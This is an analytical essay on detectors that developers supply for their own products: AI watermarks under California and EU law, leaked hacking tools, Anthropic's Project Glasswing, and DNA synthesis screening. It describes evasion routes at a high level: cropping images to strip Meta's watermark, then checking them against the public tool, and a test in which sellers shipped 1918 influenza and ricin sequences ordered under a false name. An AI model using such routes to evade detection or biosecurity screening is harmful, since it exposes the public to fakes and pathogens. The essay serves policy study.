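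OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the watermark as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Rijo, the company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere it would leave text from those products unmarked by default, though businesses that build on its models could turn the watermark on in any country. Researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector, which doesn't identify the user who generated the text.

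The law led OpenAI to add a watermark, which four-to-one public support had not done. But students in the EU still have little reason to worry about the watermark, because few teachers can check for it. OpenAI says it restricted the detector because of missed watermarks and false positives, which is consistent with the reasons it gave in 2024. A company that mainly wanted to keep its customers would probably have restricted the detector too.

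Anthropic marks text from its new models worldwide, although the legal duty applies only in the EU, as United Nations University points out. So a company may do more than the law requires, even when a rival leaves its own text unmarked in most countries. But Anthropic restricts its text detector too, so its customers are also unlikely to be caught.

### What California and the EU require

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024, and its main requirements took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act applied at first to companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users and were publicly available in the state. Each company must provide a free public tool for checking whether its generator made or altered an image, video or audio recording. The Act doesn't require a tool for detecting generated text, which is the kind of detection OpenAI's users had objected to.

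The company must also put a hidden mark in the output that identifies the company, the generator and the time of creation. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

A second law, SB 1000, changed these rules on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, according to the bill's history and text on CalMatters (2026). It removed the million-user threshold, so small companies now have the same duties. It also lets a company send users to a third party's tool instead of building its own. That tool must meet the same requirements, read the company's marks and be easy to find from the generator.

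The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, lists no opponents of the bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, offered its support if legislators made further amendments, including an exemption for generators sold to businesses. Under the bill, companies would no longer have to offer users the option of a visible label.

Neither version of the law sets a minimum detection rate. The hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as technically feasible. A company must collect feedback and use it in "any attempt to improve" its tool, but doesn't have to attempt any improvement. Knott and colleagues wanted developers to prove that their detectors were reliable before releasing a generator. California requires developers to provide a tool but gives them a lot of freedom over how well it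 works.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generators, including text, so that software can detect it. Very short text is exempt. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and the 82 signatories to its part on marking and detection have also agreed to build a detector.

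The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that worked on this part of the code, who describe the European rules as aligned with California's. One of the chairs, Dino Pedreschi, co-wrote the original proposal to make developers supply detectors.

The penalties differ far more than the duties. In California, a company that goes a whole year without a tool owes about $1.8 million, plus the other side's legal costs. For a company with annual revenue of $1 billion, that penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue, so paying it might be cheaper than providing a detector that drove away even a few customers. The AI Act allows fines for breaches of Article 50 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, so the same company could be fined up to $30 million. This may help explain why OpenAI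 started marking text in Europe first, although California's law wouldn't have required it to mark text.

### Thirteen companies and their tools

In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the tools that the new laws were supposed to produce. They chose thirteen companies whose generators had enough users to meet California's original threshold. These included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as smaller specialists such as the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. They left out Anthropic because its models don't make photorealistic images or videos.

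Seven of the thirteen appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, and only one of the available tools recognised every image from its own company's generator.

The missing tools are the more worrying result. Even a good detector can fall short of recognising every image through bad luck. If it catches 98% of its company's images, there is a 55% chance that it will miss at least one in a test of 40. Bad luck doesn't explain why a company has no tool at all. Since SB 1000, however, a company without a tool may be able to comply with California law by directing its users to somebody else's, so the same count today could include some compliant companies.

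### Meta's cropped images

Meta introduced its image generator, Muse Image, in July 2026 with a watermark called Content Seal and a preview of a tool to detect it. Meta claimed the watermark would survive when users "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" an image, according to *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026).

Within days, Vyas and Davis tested this claim for Reuters. They generated 40 images with Muse Image, and the detector recognised all of them. After they cropped each image to between about a third and a half of its original size, the detector missed 22 of the 40 (55%). (Yildirim mistakenly reports 55% as the share it recognised.) With only 40 images, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, but even 40% would be a poor result for an edit that anyone can make on a phone.

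Meta replied that the tool was a preview, and that the watermark was designed to survive common edits but heavy cropping might destroy the signal. This explanation is technically reasonable, but it is much narrower than what the company said at the launch. Two reporters found the limit with only 40 images, so Meta could easily have found it first and told users.

A detector with this weakness can still be useful. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. Most people who share a generated picture have no reason to remove its watermark. But someone who wants to pass off a fake as genuine can crop it, check it with the public tool and post it once the tool finds no watermark.

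### Labels on social media

A working detector also does little good if the company ignores its results. In a September 2025 audit, Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (about 33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own generator but no other AI videos.

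Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. They embed the identifying signal, know how to read it and run the sites where the material appears, so they don't need anyone else's cooperation to label it. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said that labelling was still a work in progress.

The audit tested labels, so it didn't measure how often the detectors behind them worked. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to lead the C2PA coalition, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance metadata but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users. From 1 January 2027, California law will place further duties on large platforms, including reading provenance data in standard formats, according to TechInformed. Repeating the audit with the same 516 posts would be a good test of whether the law changes anything.

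### Rivals with the same watermark

OpenAI's approach to images and audio is more encouraging. In July 2026 the company extended its use of Google's SynthID watermark from images to audio. Its free public tool now checks audio files and PDFs as well as images, and shows which signals it found. Other companies can build the same check into their own software.

The two rivals share a way of marking files, but OpenAI's checker recognises only material from OpenAI's products. In May, OpenAI said it aimed to support efforts to check material from several companies, and SB 1000 now gives developers a legal reason to do so. Several developers could send their users to one outside tool that reads all their marks, much like the combined service Knott and colleagues proposed.

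Sharing a watermark reduces the commercial problem in OpenAI's survey, because a user who dislikes SynthID can't avoid it by switching between these companies. It also means each company doesn't have to invent its own. But someone who learns to remove SynthID from Google's images may be able to remove it from OpenAI's too, and OpenAI now depends partly on a competitor to keep its detector effective.

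OpenAI used textGrain for text instead of Google's SynthID. Rijo reports that textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives, including SynthID, in OpenAI's own comparisons, but OpenAI published no figures for them. OpenAI plans to make textGrain open source, which would let other developers adopt it. Since Anthropic uses SynthID for its text, anyone who wants to check an essay currently needs access to at least two detectors.

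Switching to a new kind of detector can also improve detection of a developer's latest images without helping to detect older fakes already in circulation. OpenAI's 2024 classifier recognised DALL-E 3 images without needing a watermark, whereas the public tool that followed looks only for watermarks and metadata. A screenshot of a DALL-E 3 image taken in 2024 has neither the metadata nor a SynthID watermark, so the new tool can't detect it.

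### Are weak incentives to blame?

Developers have little to gain from a good detector and may lose customers because of it. They benefit slightly from a bad one, since it is harder to blame a generator for a fake that its own detector misses. But detectors could be missing or unreliable for other reasons.

Many of the tools are new. The EBU notes that Meta and TikTok, among others, launched detectors in the months around the August deadline. Early versions of most software have faults, which could explain why Meta's detector missed so many cropped images, but not why Meta advertised that the watermark would survive cropping.

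Detection is also technically hard, especially for text, where moderate editing destroys most of the signal. Changing OpenAI's incentives wouldn't solve that problem. Difficulty is a weaker excuse for images, because cropping had little effect on OpenAI's 2024 image classifier in the company's own tests, although it didn't say how much of each picture it had cropped. Difficulty also can't explain why a company has no tool at all, because it could at least offer one that reads C2PA metadata, an established standard.

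Companies covered by the original law had nearly two years to prepare, which seems long enough to build a basic checker. California passed that law in 2024 and meant it to apply from 1 January 2026, but California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a later bill, postponed it to August. Companies can argue more convincingly that the rules were uncertain than that they had too little time. Legislators were still rewriting the rules when the deadline arrived, and a company that expected SB 1000 to pass had good reason to wait, since it might soon be able to use an outside tool. Companies that SB 1000 covered for the first time had no such warning period, because the bill took effect immediately.

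OpenAI started with detectors for images and audio. It said in 2024 that these were riskier than text, but they are probably also where detection loses it the fewest customers, since many people want to hide that AI wrote their essay, while fewer need to hide that AI made their picture. Both explanations fit equally well, so we can't infer much about OpenAI's motives from the order in which it released its detectors.

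### Tests that could separate the explanations

Indicator and WITNESS could repeat their test in the spring of 2027 with the same companies and methods. If the problem was new tools or short deadlines, most of the missing tools should exist by then, and most of the others should work better. The August results can't show how companies responded to the EU's deadline for existing systems, which passed only on 2 December.

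The new test should include more images. If the true recognition rate of Meta's detector for heavily cropped images rose from 45% to 60%, testers would need about 170 images in each round to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. That is roughly four times as many as Reuters used.

Testers could check whether the technology is to blame by putting the best published watermark on similar pictures and cropping them the same way. If that watermark survived and Content Seal didn't, Meta could have done better with existing methods. If both failed, Meta's explanation would look much stronger, and the main fault would be its advertising.

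Incentives are harder to measure, but comparing countries and companies can help. Outside the EU, Claude's text carries a watermark and ChatGPT's normally doesn't, so users who object can switch. In the EU, both companies' text is due to carry one. If Claude lost users to ChatGPT outside the EU but not within it, that would suggest that the commercial risk found in OpenAI's 2023 survey is real. But many other things affect which model people use, and watermarking may have only a small effect while so few people have access to the detectors.

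OpenAI says it wants to learn from using the textGrain watermark in Europe before going further. If the watermark works well there for a year, with few false accusations, and OpenAI still doesn't extend it to other countries, caution will no longer be a good explanation for limiting it to Europe.

Enforcement would also test whether companies could improve their detectors. If California fined one company for a poor detector and its rivals' detectors improved within weeks, the rivals could presumably have improved them earlier. If nothing changed, either the fine was too small to matter or the companies were already doing what they could. Testers could tell which by checking whether the same companies did better in the EU, where the fines are larger.

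Finally, testers should try each detector in the week a developer releases a new generator and again a year later, using images from both the new generator and older ones. A detector that works at launch, when journalists are paying attention, may stop recognising old images after the developer changes its watermark. Neither the Reuters test nor the Indicator and WITNESS test followed a detector over time, so we know very little about how long developers keep detectors working.

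## Who responds faster? Evidence from malware and software flaws

Hacking tools have been around much longer than AI image generators, and the makers of several have lost control of them. Three well-documented cases involve a security company, a spy agency and the owners of a commercial testing tool. The security company helped defenders on the day it announced the theft, but in the other two cases help took years.

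### FireEye's stolen tools

The American security company FireEye had a red team, which attacked clients' networks with their permission to find weak points. On 8 December 2020, FireEye (2020) announced that government-backed hackers had stolen the team's tools. In the same statement, it published hundreds of rules for detecting the tools, in formats that other organisations' scanners could read. It also listed known software flaws to repair so that the tools would be less useful.

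CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed defenders to the rules the same day in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020). Two days later, IBM (2020) showed its customers how to protect themselves and counted more than 300 rules. Palo Alto Networks, a FireEye competitor, used the rules to improve its own products and wrote that FireEye had done more than it had to and more than other companies had in the past.

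An outsider could hardly have reacted this fast. Palo Alto Networks pointed out that neither the tools nor their digital fingerprints were public. Some were versions of programs defenders already knew, but for the rest, defenders would have had to wait until the thieves attacked somebody and left a copy behind.

The amount of harm the rules prevented is harder to judge. FireEye didn't say when the theft took place, so the thieves may already have had the tools for some time. Neither FireEye nor the government knew of any attack that used them. FireEye also gave up very little by publishing the rules, because the tools were no longer secret and a company that sells protection gains from looking helpful.

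### EternalBlue and the choice to keep a flaw secret

The US National Security Agency (NSA) builds hacking tools for spying. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft didn't know about. The main dates are:

- Before 2014: the NSA finds the flaw, which it goes on to use for more than five years.
- August 2016: a group called the Shadow Brokers starts leaking stolen NSA tools and threatens to leak more.
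- By early 2017: the NSA, having learned of the theft, warns Microsoft.
- 14 March 2017: Microsoft releases a repair.
- 14 April 2017: the Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue.
- 12 May 2017: criminals release WannaCry, ransomware that spreads with the help of EternalBlue.

WannaCry reached 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017), and disrupted hospitals, factories and universities. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. Security experts told Fortune that those users and the Shadow Brokers were more to blame than the NSA, which had warned Microsoft before the leak. Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, agrees that the warning prevented a much worse disaster, but blames the NSA for keeping such a dangerous flaw secret for years. The national security blog emptywheel (2017) argued on the day of the leak that the agency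 had already had at least 96 days to warn Microsoft about the leaked files.

The government has had a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since 2010. When an agency finds a flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to keep it secret for spying or tell the company that can fix it. They consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how badly the government needs the intelligence and how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

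The NSA's director said that the government disclosed 91% of the flaws it found. The other 9%, which included EternalBlue until thieves stole it, could still account for much of the risk, because the flaws most useful for spying are often the most dangerous.

Secrecy protects the public only while nobody else has the flaw. Schneier and two Harvard colleagues examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that other people rediscover 15 to 20% of them within a year. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, using a smaller and different set, put the figure below 6%. If r is the chance of rediscovery in a year, and it stays the same each year, then:

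chance that somebody else finds the flaw within n years = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Over five years, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw is 56 to 67% on Schneier's estimate and at most 27% on RAND's. People at the NSA reply that the flaws they hold are harder to find than the ones in these studies. But others can also obtain a flaw by capturing or stealing a tool that uses it. The Hacker News' *nsa hacking tools* reports that the security firm Symantec found a group linked to Chinese intelligence had used some of the NSA's tools almost a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them.

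Outsiders still find it hard to judge whether the process works well. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, reports in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had considered and withheld in earlier years. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 have been fixed, because the agencies don't collect that information. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, adds that the agencies can exclude some flaws from the process. Schneier would let the government keep a flaw secret for six months, with one possible six-month extension.

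Both FireEye and the NSA helped defenders only after thieves had their tools. The NSA had more to lose by speaking earlier, because a repair would have made the tool useless. Its tools could also do more harm. FireEye's exploited no unknown flaws, and the company had built them largely from malware it had seen in real attacks, while the NSA's were purpose-made weapons that others used to do more than $10 billion of damage, according to an account quoted by Schneier (2020), in *FireEye Hacked*. So the two cases don't prove that a quick warning makes a tenfold or hundredfold difference, but they suggest that a developer helps fastest when it no longer has a secret to protect.

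### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder. It went on sale in 2012, and by 2020 a licence cost $3,500 a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). The original maker, Strategic Cyber, screened people who asked to try or buy it. But criminals pirated it, and Britain's National Crime Agency says it has been known since the mid-2010s as their favourite way into a network.

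Outsiders built the detectors for pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Some of these copies couldn't get updates, so they became easier to recognise as they aged, and researchers at the security firm Recorded Future used this to detect them. Cisco published detection signatures in 2020. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* reports that Google released 165 more in November 2022 after analysing 34 pirated versions.

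VirusTotal, a Google service where people worldwide upload suspicious files, explains how to make such rules in *Stopping Cobalt Strike with YARA* (2022). An analyst collects samples of every version, looks for features that they share but hardly any other files have, and writes a loose rule that catches too much. The analyst then tightens the rule, runs it against a collection of legitimate software to find false positives, and tries it on new uploads.

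Google left the current version of Cobalt Strike out of its detection rules so that they wouldn't flag paying customers. Pirated copies were usually one release behind, according to IT World Canada's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors' use of Cobalt Strike*, so the omission probably weakened detection only slightly. But a criminal with the current version would have escaped these rules.

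A comment in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) complains that Cobalt Strike's previous owner, Strategic Cyber, restricted purchases by security vendors, which needed to study the program. Its next owner, Fortra, worked with defenders instead. On 31 March 2023, a US court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a healthcare security group to disrupt the servers that criminals used to run pirated copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links those copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

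Fortra's main contribution, unlike FireEye's, was its copyright in the code, which gave the group another legal claim against people using pirated copies. Outsiders could already recognise those copies. Fortra also changed the program to block the methods pirates had used on older versions. In June 2024, police forces and security companies reported 690 addresses to internet providers in 27 countries for running the software, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

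By March 2025, Fortra was reporting an 80% fall in unauthorised copies over two years. The average time from detection to takedown had dropped below one week in the United States and two weeks worldwide. These are Fortra's own figures, and they don't show that attacks fell by as much. Some criminals had started using rival programs before the joint action. Still, a takedown within two weeks is a big improvement for a program that criminals had been abusing since the mid-2010s.

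### Why malware detection grew up outside

Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread on floppy disks in 1986. It contained the names, address and telephone numbers of the two brothers in Pakistan who wrote it, and invited victims to contact them for "vaccination". Most later virus writers hid their identities, so victims could not ask them for a cure. Companies that had no part in creating the viruses began selling programs to find and remove them.

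FireEye's detection rules covered only its own tools, and Fortra can help only with Cobalt Strike. A hospital needs protection from every attacker, including criminals and government spies who won't provide detection rules for the malware they develop. An antivirus company can collect samples from thousands of victims and protect all its customers against a program even if it never identifies the author.

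The drawback of this arrangement is that somebody usually has to be attacked before anyone can write a signature. A cooperative developer can sometimes prevent this by supplying rules before the first attack, as FireEye may have done. It makes sense for outsiders to run the detection service and for developers to share whatever they have with them right away.

Outsiders also have to keep up when criminals change tools. Google's rules work in products from many vendors, so one team's analysis could protect all their customers. Those customers pay for this work, though they may find it hard to tell a good product from a bad one.

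### Project Glasswing: help before the attack

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, an unusually large attempt to help defenders in advance. The company gave selected organisations early access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In this case the dangerous capability is also the detector, because the skill that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's owner find it.

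Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could.

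Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Reading two million tokens of code and writing 200,000 would therefore cost $75, far less than a few days of an expert's time. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most it could affect more than 100 million people. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, and the Glasswing members have moved to one of these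 levels.

### Thousands of flaws found, few repaired

By 22 May, according to Anthropic's first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with much less to show in repairs:

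| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, nearly all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for reports straight away.)

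Repairs were slow partly because the project was new, and Anthropic expected many more within the 90 days that the industry normally allows before a flaw becomes public. But open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and many were already struggling with poor AI-generated bug reports. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses with paid staff moved much faster. In three weeks, customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

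Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months. Anthropic had made 26,153 findings by then, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. A separate Anthropic dashboard listed 421. Even by the higher count, maintainers had fixed about one finding in 62. Fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer, so much of the delay came before anyone could start a repair. Anthropic also explains the delay this way, saying that people have to check each finding first.

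Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat his count. He found that the model rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of them. Exaggerated warnings waste the time of the people who are already the bottleneck. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of its checked findings are real, partly because the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because rejecting a false report takes less time than repairing a real flaw.

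The slow repairs matter because the head start is short. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He expected open-weight models to catch up at finding flaws in about six months. (The column's author discloses that he is engaged to an Anthropic employee.) If Stamos was right, criminals could also find a flaw that the model found in April and nobody had fixed by October. Anthropic first promised $100 million for using the model and only $4 million for open-source groups. In June it said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

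### One company chooses whom to protect

Under Glasswing, Anthropic decides who gets the best defence first. Its criterion of possible harm to more than 100 million people is sensible when there are few places, but a company that supplies software to small hospitals in one country might not meet it. Anthropic also holds details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. The NSA was in a similar position with EternalBlue, although it meant to keep its flaw secret and Anthropic means to report what it finds. In either case, the public is at risk until somebody fixes the flaw.

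Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company asks people to trust figures they can't check, and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic replies that publishing details before a repair would help attackers. For some flaws it published a hash of the details instead, so that once it releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they haven't changed. This proves that Anthropic had the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the finding was correct or serious. There is some outside evidence of the model's ability. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

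Anthropic also develops models that make attacks easier and sells access to them for defence, along with Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code. Both are easier to sell when the models look more frightening. Anthropic's best answer is that other companies were about to build similar models anyway, so staying out of the market would have left defenders worse off. It also paid for much of the early work. That is a good defence of starting Glasswing, but Anthropic still has a commercial interest in how it describes the danger.

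Singh argues on the competition website ProMarket that Glasswing may break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law that forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. The partners include direct competitors, and they exchange technical information in private. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller rivals can't, and CrowdStrike gets a model that smaller security firms lack. Singh also notes that some critics consider the safety argument a marketing trick and an excuse for not sharing the model more widely.

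The point about sharing information is stronger. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, so a claim of an illegal boycott would require evidence that the partners had agreed with Anthropic, or with one another, to keep rivals out. The additions in June and the applications since October also make the exclusion less severe than it was when Singh wrote. But smaller firms that get access months later still miss the months when it was most valuable.

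As a modest remedy, she suggests that Anthropic describe the project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the Covid pandemic. It could limit what the partners share to security risks and set an end date for exclusive access. But a letter wouldn't settle which organisations deserve protection first. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but the applications that opened in October still go to Anthropic.

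## DNA synthesis: sellers' own screening and shared outside tools

A company that sells synthetic DNA sees each order before making the DNA, so it can stop a dangerous sale without waiting for an attack. Unlike most people who write malware, it is a legitimate business that governments can regulate. Several of the largest sellers have screened their orders voluntarily for nearly two decades. Other sellers can now buy a screening tool or get one free, but most give no public sign of using one.

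### From order to shipment

Screening software compares each part of an order with a large database of known sequences, most of them harmless. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* calls this a rule-out test, because the aim is to be confident that an order is safe.

Some flags are for harmless genes, such as those a regulated bacterium uses to digest sugar, and a biologist can clear these. If the sequence looks dangerous, the seller checks the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* lists the main questions as who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated research is plausible. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, publishes free forms for these checks. According to *Implementing emerging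 customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, every new customer fills in one form, and anyone who orders a sequence of concern fills in another about what it is for.

Nearly everyone who orders such a sequence wants it for legitimate research, such as developing a vaccine. Even a correct flag almost never identifies a criminal, so sellers must also check the customer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the large sellers' trade body, has a shared database of regulated pathogens. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), its members supply genes from those pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research.

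*Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) found that human review of ambiguous orders makes up most of the cost of screening. The cost therefore depends heavily on how broad the definition of a sequence of concern is. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* (2024) found that screening software flagged 4.5 times as many sequences under a broader definition recommended by the US government. A seller that writes its own list of sequences of concern can save money by keeping the list short.

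### In-house, bought or free

A seller that builds its own screening system needs experts in molecular biology, bioinformatics and computing. Many sellers still prefer to build their own, because an order can reveal a customer's unpublished invention. Sellers often promise in their contracts not to show a customer's sequences to anyone else, and some consider that promise critical to their business, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

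A DNA seller that doesn't want to build its own screening tool can buy one from a company such as Aclid, Battelle or RTX BBN. Free alternatives include two from non-profits. IBBIS offers the Common Mechanism, open-source software that a seller can run itself. The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland runs a central service that checks orders without being able to read them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Companies and Available Tools to Assist Providers and Manufacturers* describes all of these, mostly in the toolmakers' own words.

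| | In-house system | Commercial screening company | Free non-profit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | Specialist staff and constant updates | A continuing fee | No fee, but staff must still deal with flags |
| Coverage | Practical mainly for large sellers | Any seller willing to pay | Any seller willing to install it |
| Secrecy of orders | Orders stay inside the company | Depends on where the software runs | Orders stay with the seller (Common Mechanism) or leave only in scrambled form (SecureDNA) |
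| Incentives | The seller pays for every false alarm | The toolmaker wants to please sellers, who dislike false alarms | The toolmaker wants wide use and has no sales to lose |

Under all three arrangements, the seller normally decides whether to ship a flagged order. The seller still has an interest in making the sale, even if an outside tool leaves it unable to claim that it didn't know what it was selling.

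### How SecureDNA keeps both secrets

Customers want to keep their orders secret from the screening service. The people who compile hazard lists want to keep those lists secret too, because knowing exactly what is on them would help someone evade screening. A central service that received orders and compared them with a list would have to hold both secrets.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how SecureDNA avoids this. It uses a group of computers called keyservers, which hold a secret number k. In simplified form, the check works like this:

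1. The seller's software cuts the order into short overlapping stretches and turns each one into a number, x.
2. It picks a random number b and sends x^b to the keyservers, which can't work out x because they don't know b.
3. The keyservers raise this to the power k and send back x^(bk).
4. The seller's software cancels out b, which leaves x^k.
5. It sends x^k to the database, which stores the hazard list in the same form and looks for an identical value.

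The database can recognise a match, but without k it can't turn the values back into DNA, whether they come from an order or from its own list. (The real system does this arithmetic on an elliptic curve, where reversing a power is practically impossible.)

An ordinary hash with no secret number wouldn't keep the sequences private, because there are few enough short stretches of DNA that a snoop could hash them in bulk and look up the matches. With SecureDNA, the snoop would need the keyservers' help with every guess, and the keyservers limit requests to about the speed at which a seller could plausibly make DNA.

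A thief who stole k could still expose the information the system protects, so no single machine holds k. Each of the five keyservers has a share, and any three can do the calculation together. The system replaces the shares every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next change.

Screening still reveals to the database the length of each order and, if there is a match, which items on the list it matched. The service can also detect a suspicious combination of orders placed with different sellers, which no seller could see from its own records, but this detection works well only if most sellers join.

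Each check ends with a signed and dated receipt, so a seller can prove to a regulator that it screened an order. A laboratory with permission to work on a dangerous virus can get a digital token from its biosafety officer, and the system then lets its orders for that virus through automatically. The servers cost SecureDNA an estimated $15,000 to $30,000 a year, which is very little for a service with enough capacity for the whole world's orders. (That doesn't include the people who maintain it.)

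The cryptography protects secrets, but Baum and colleagues concede that no software can stop a company from making DNA that it never submitted for screening. They assume that commercial sellers will want to comply with the law, an assumption that is reasonable only where the law requires screening.

### How accurate are the tools?

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences that customers had ordered from sellers in the United States, Europe and China. Without permission tokens, it would have refused 0.27% of them. Thirty refusals were false alarms, or about one in 5,000 sequences. All involved relatives or mutants of known viruses that were missing from the public database of genes.

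A false-positive rate this low leaves staff with far fewer false alarms to sort out. Suppose that 0.25% of orders contain a controlled sequence, roughly the share in that sample, and that a tool catches 95% of them. RTX BBN advertises a false-positive rate below 2%. At 2%, only about 11% of the tool's flags would be right, compared with about 92% at SecureDNA's rate of 0.02%.

SecureDNA's developers ran this test and decided which flags counted as false alarms. The test also used ordinary orders, so it doesn't measure how well the tool catches someone who is trying to disguise a dangerous order.

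The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government body, organised a more independent comparison, described by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. NIST put together a set of dangerous and harmless sequences and sent it to the toolmakers without saying which were which. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of the whole set correctly. Most disagreements arose because one tool defined a sequence of concern differently or used a different method.

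This division of work was sensible because the toolmakers ran their own software, but NIST chose the test cases and scored the results. However, the test covered only baseline screening under the recommendations of the time, so a tool could pass and still miss a new threat.

### What sellers did with test orders

Good tools help only if sellers use them and act on the results. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known sellers worldwide have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The figure also counts small and large firms equally, and Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that IGSC members account for 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. But 80% by volume still leaves a serious gap, because the danger comes from the few orders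 that nobody checks.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested sellers' screening in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. With law enforcement's knowledge, the three MIT researchers used a false name to order genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus and the toxin ricin. The delivery address was that of an office-based non-profit with no laboratory. Thirty-six of the 38 sellers, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members, shipped material that they should have questioned under government guidance. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that the work was authorised.

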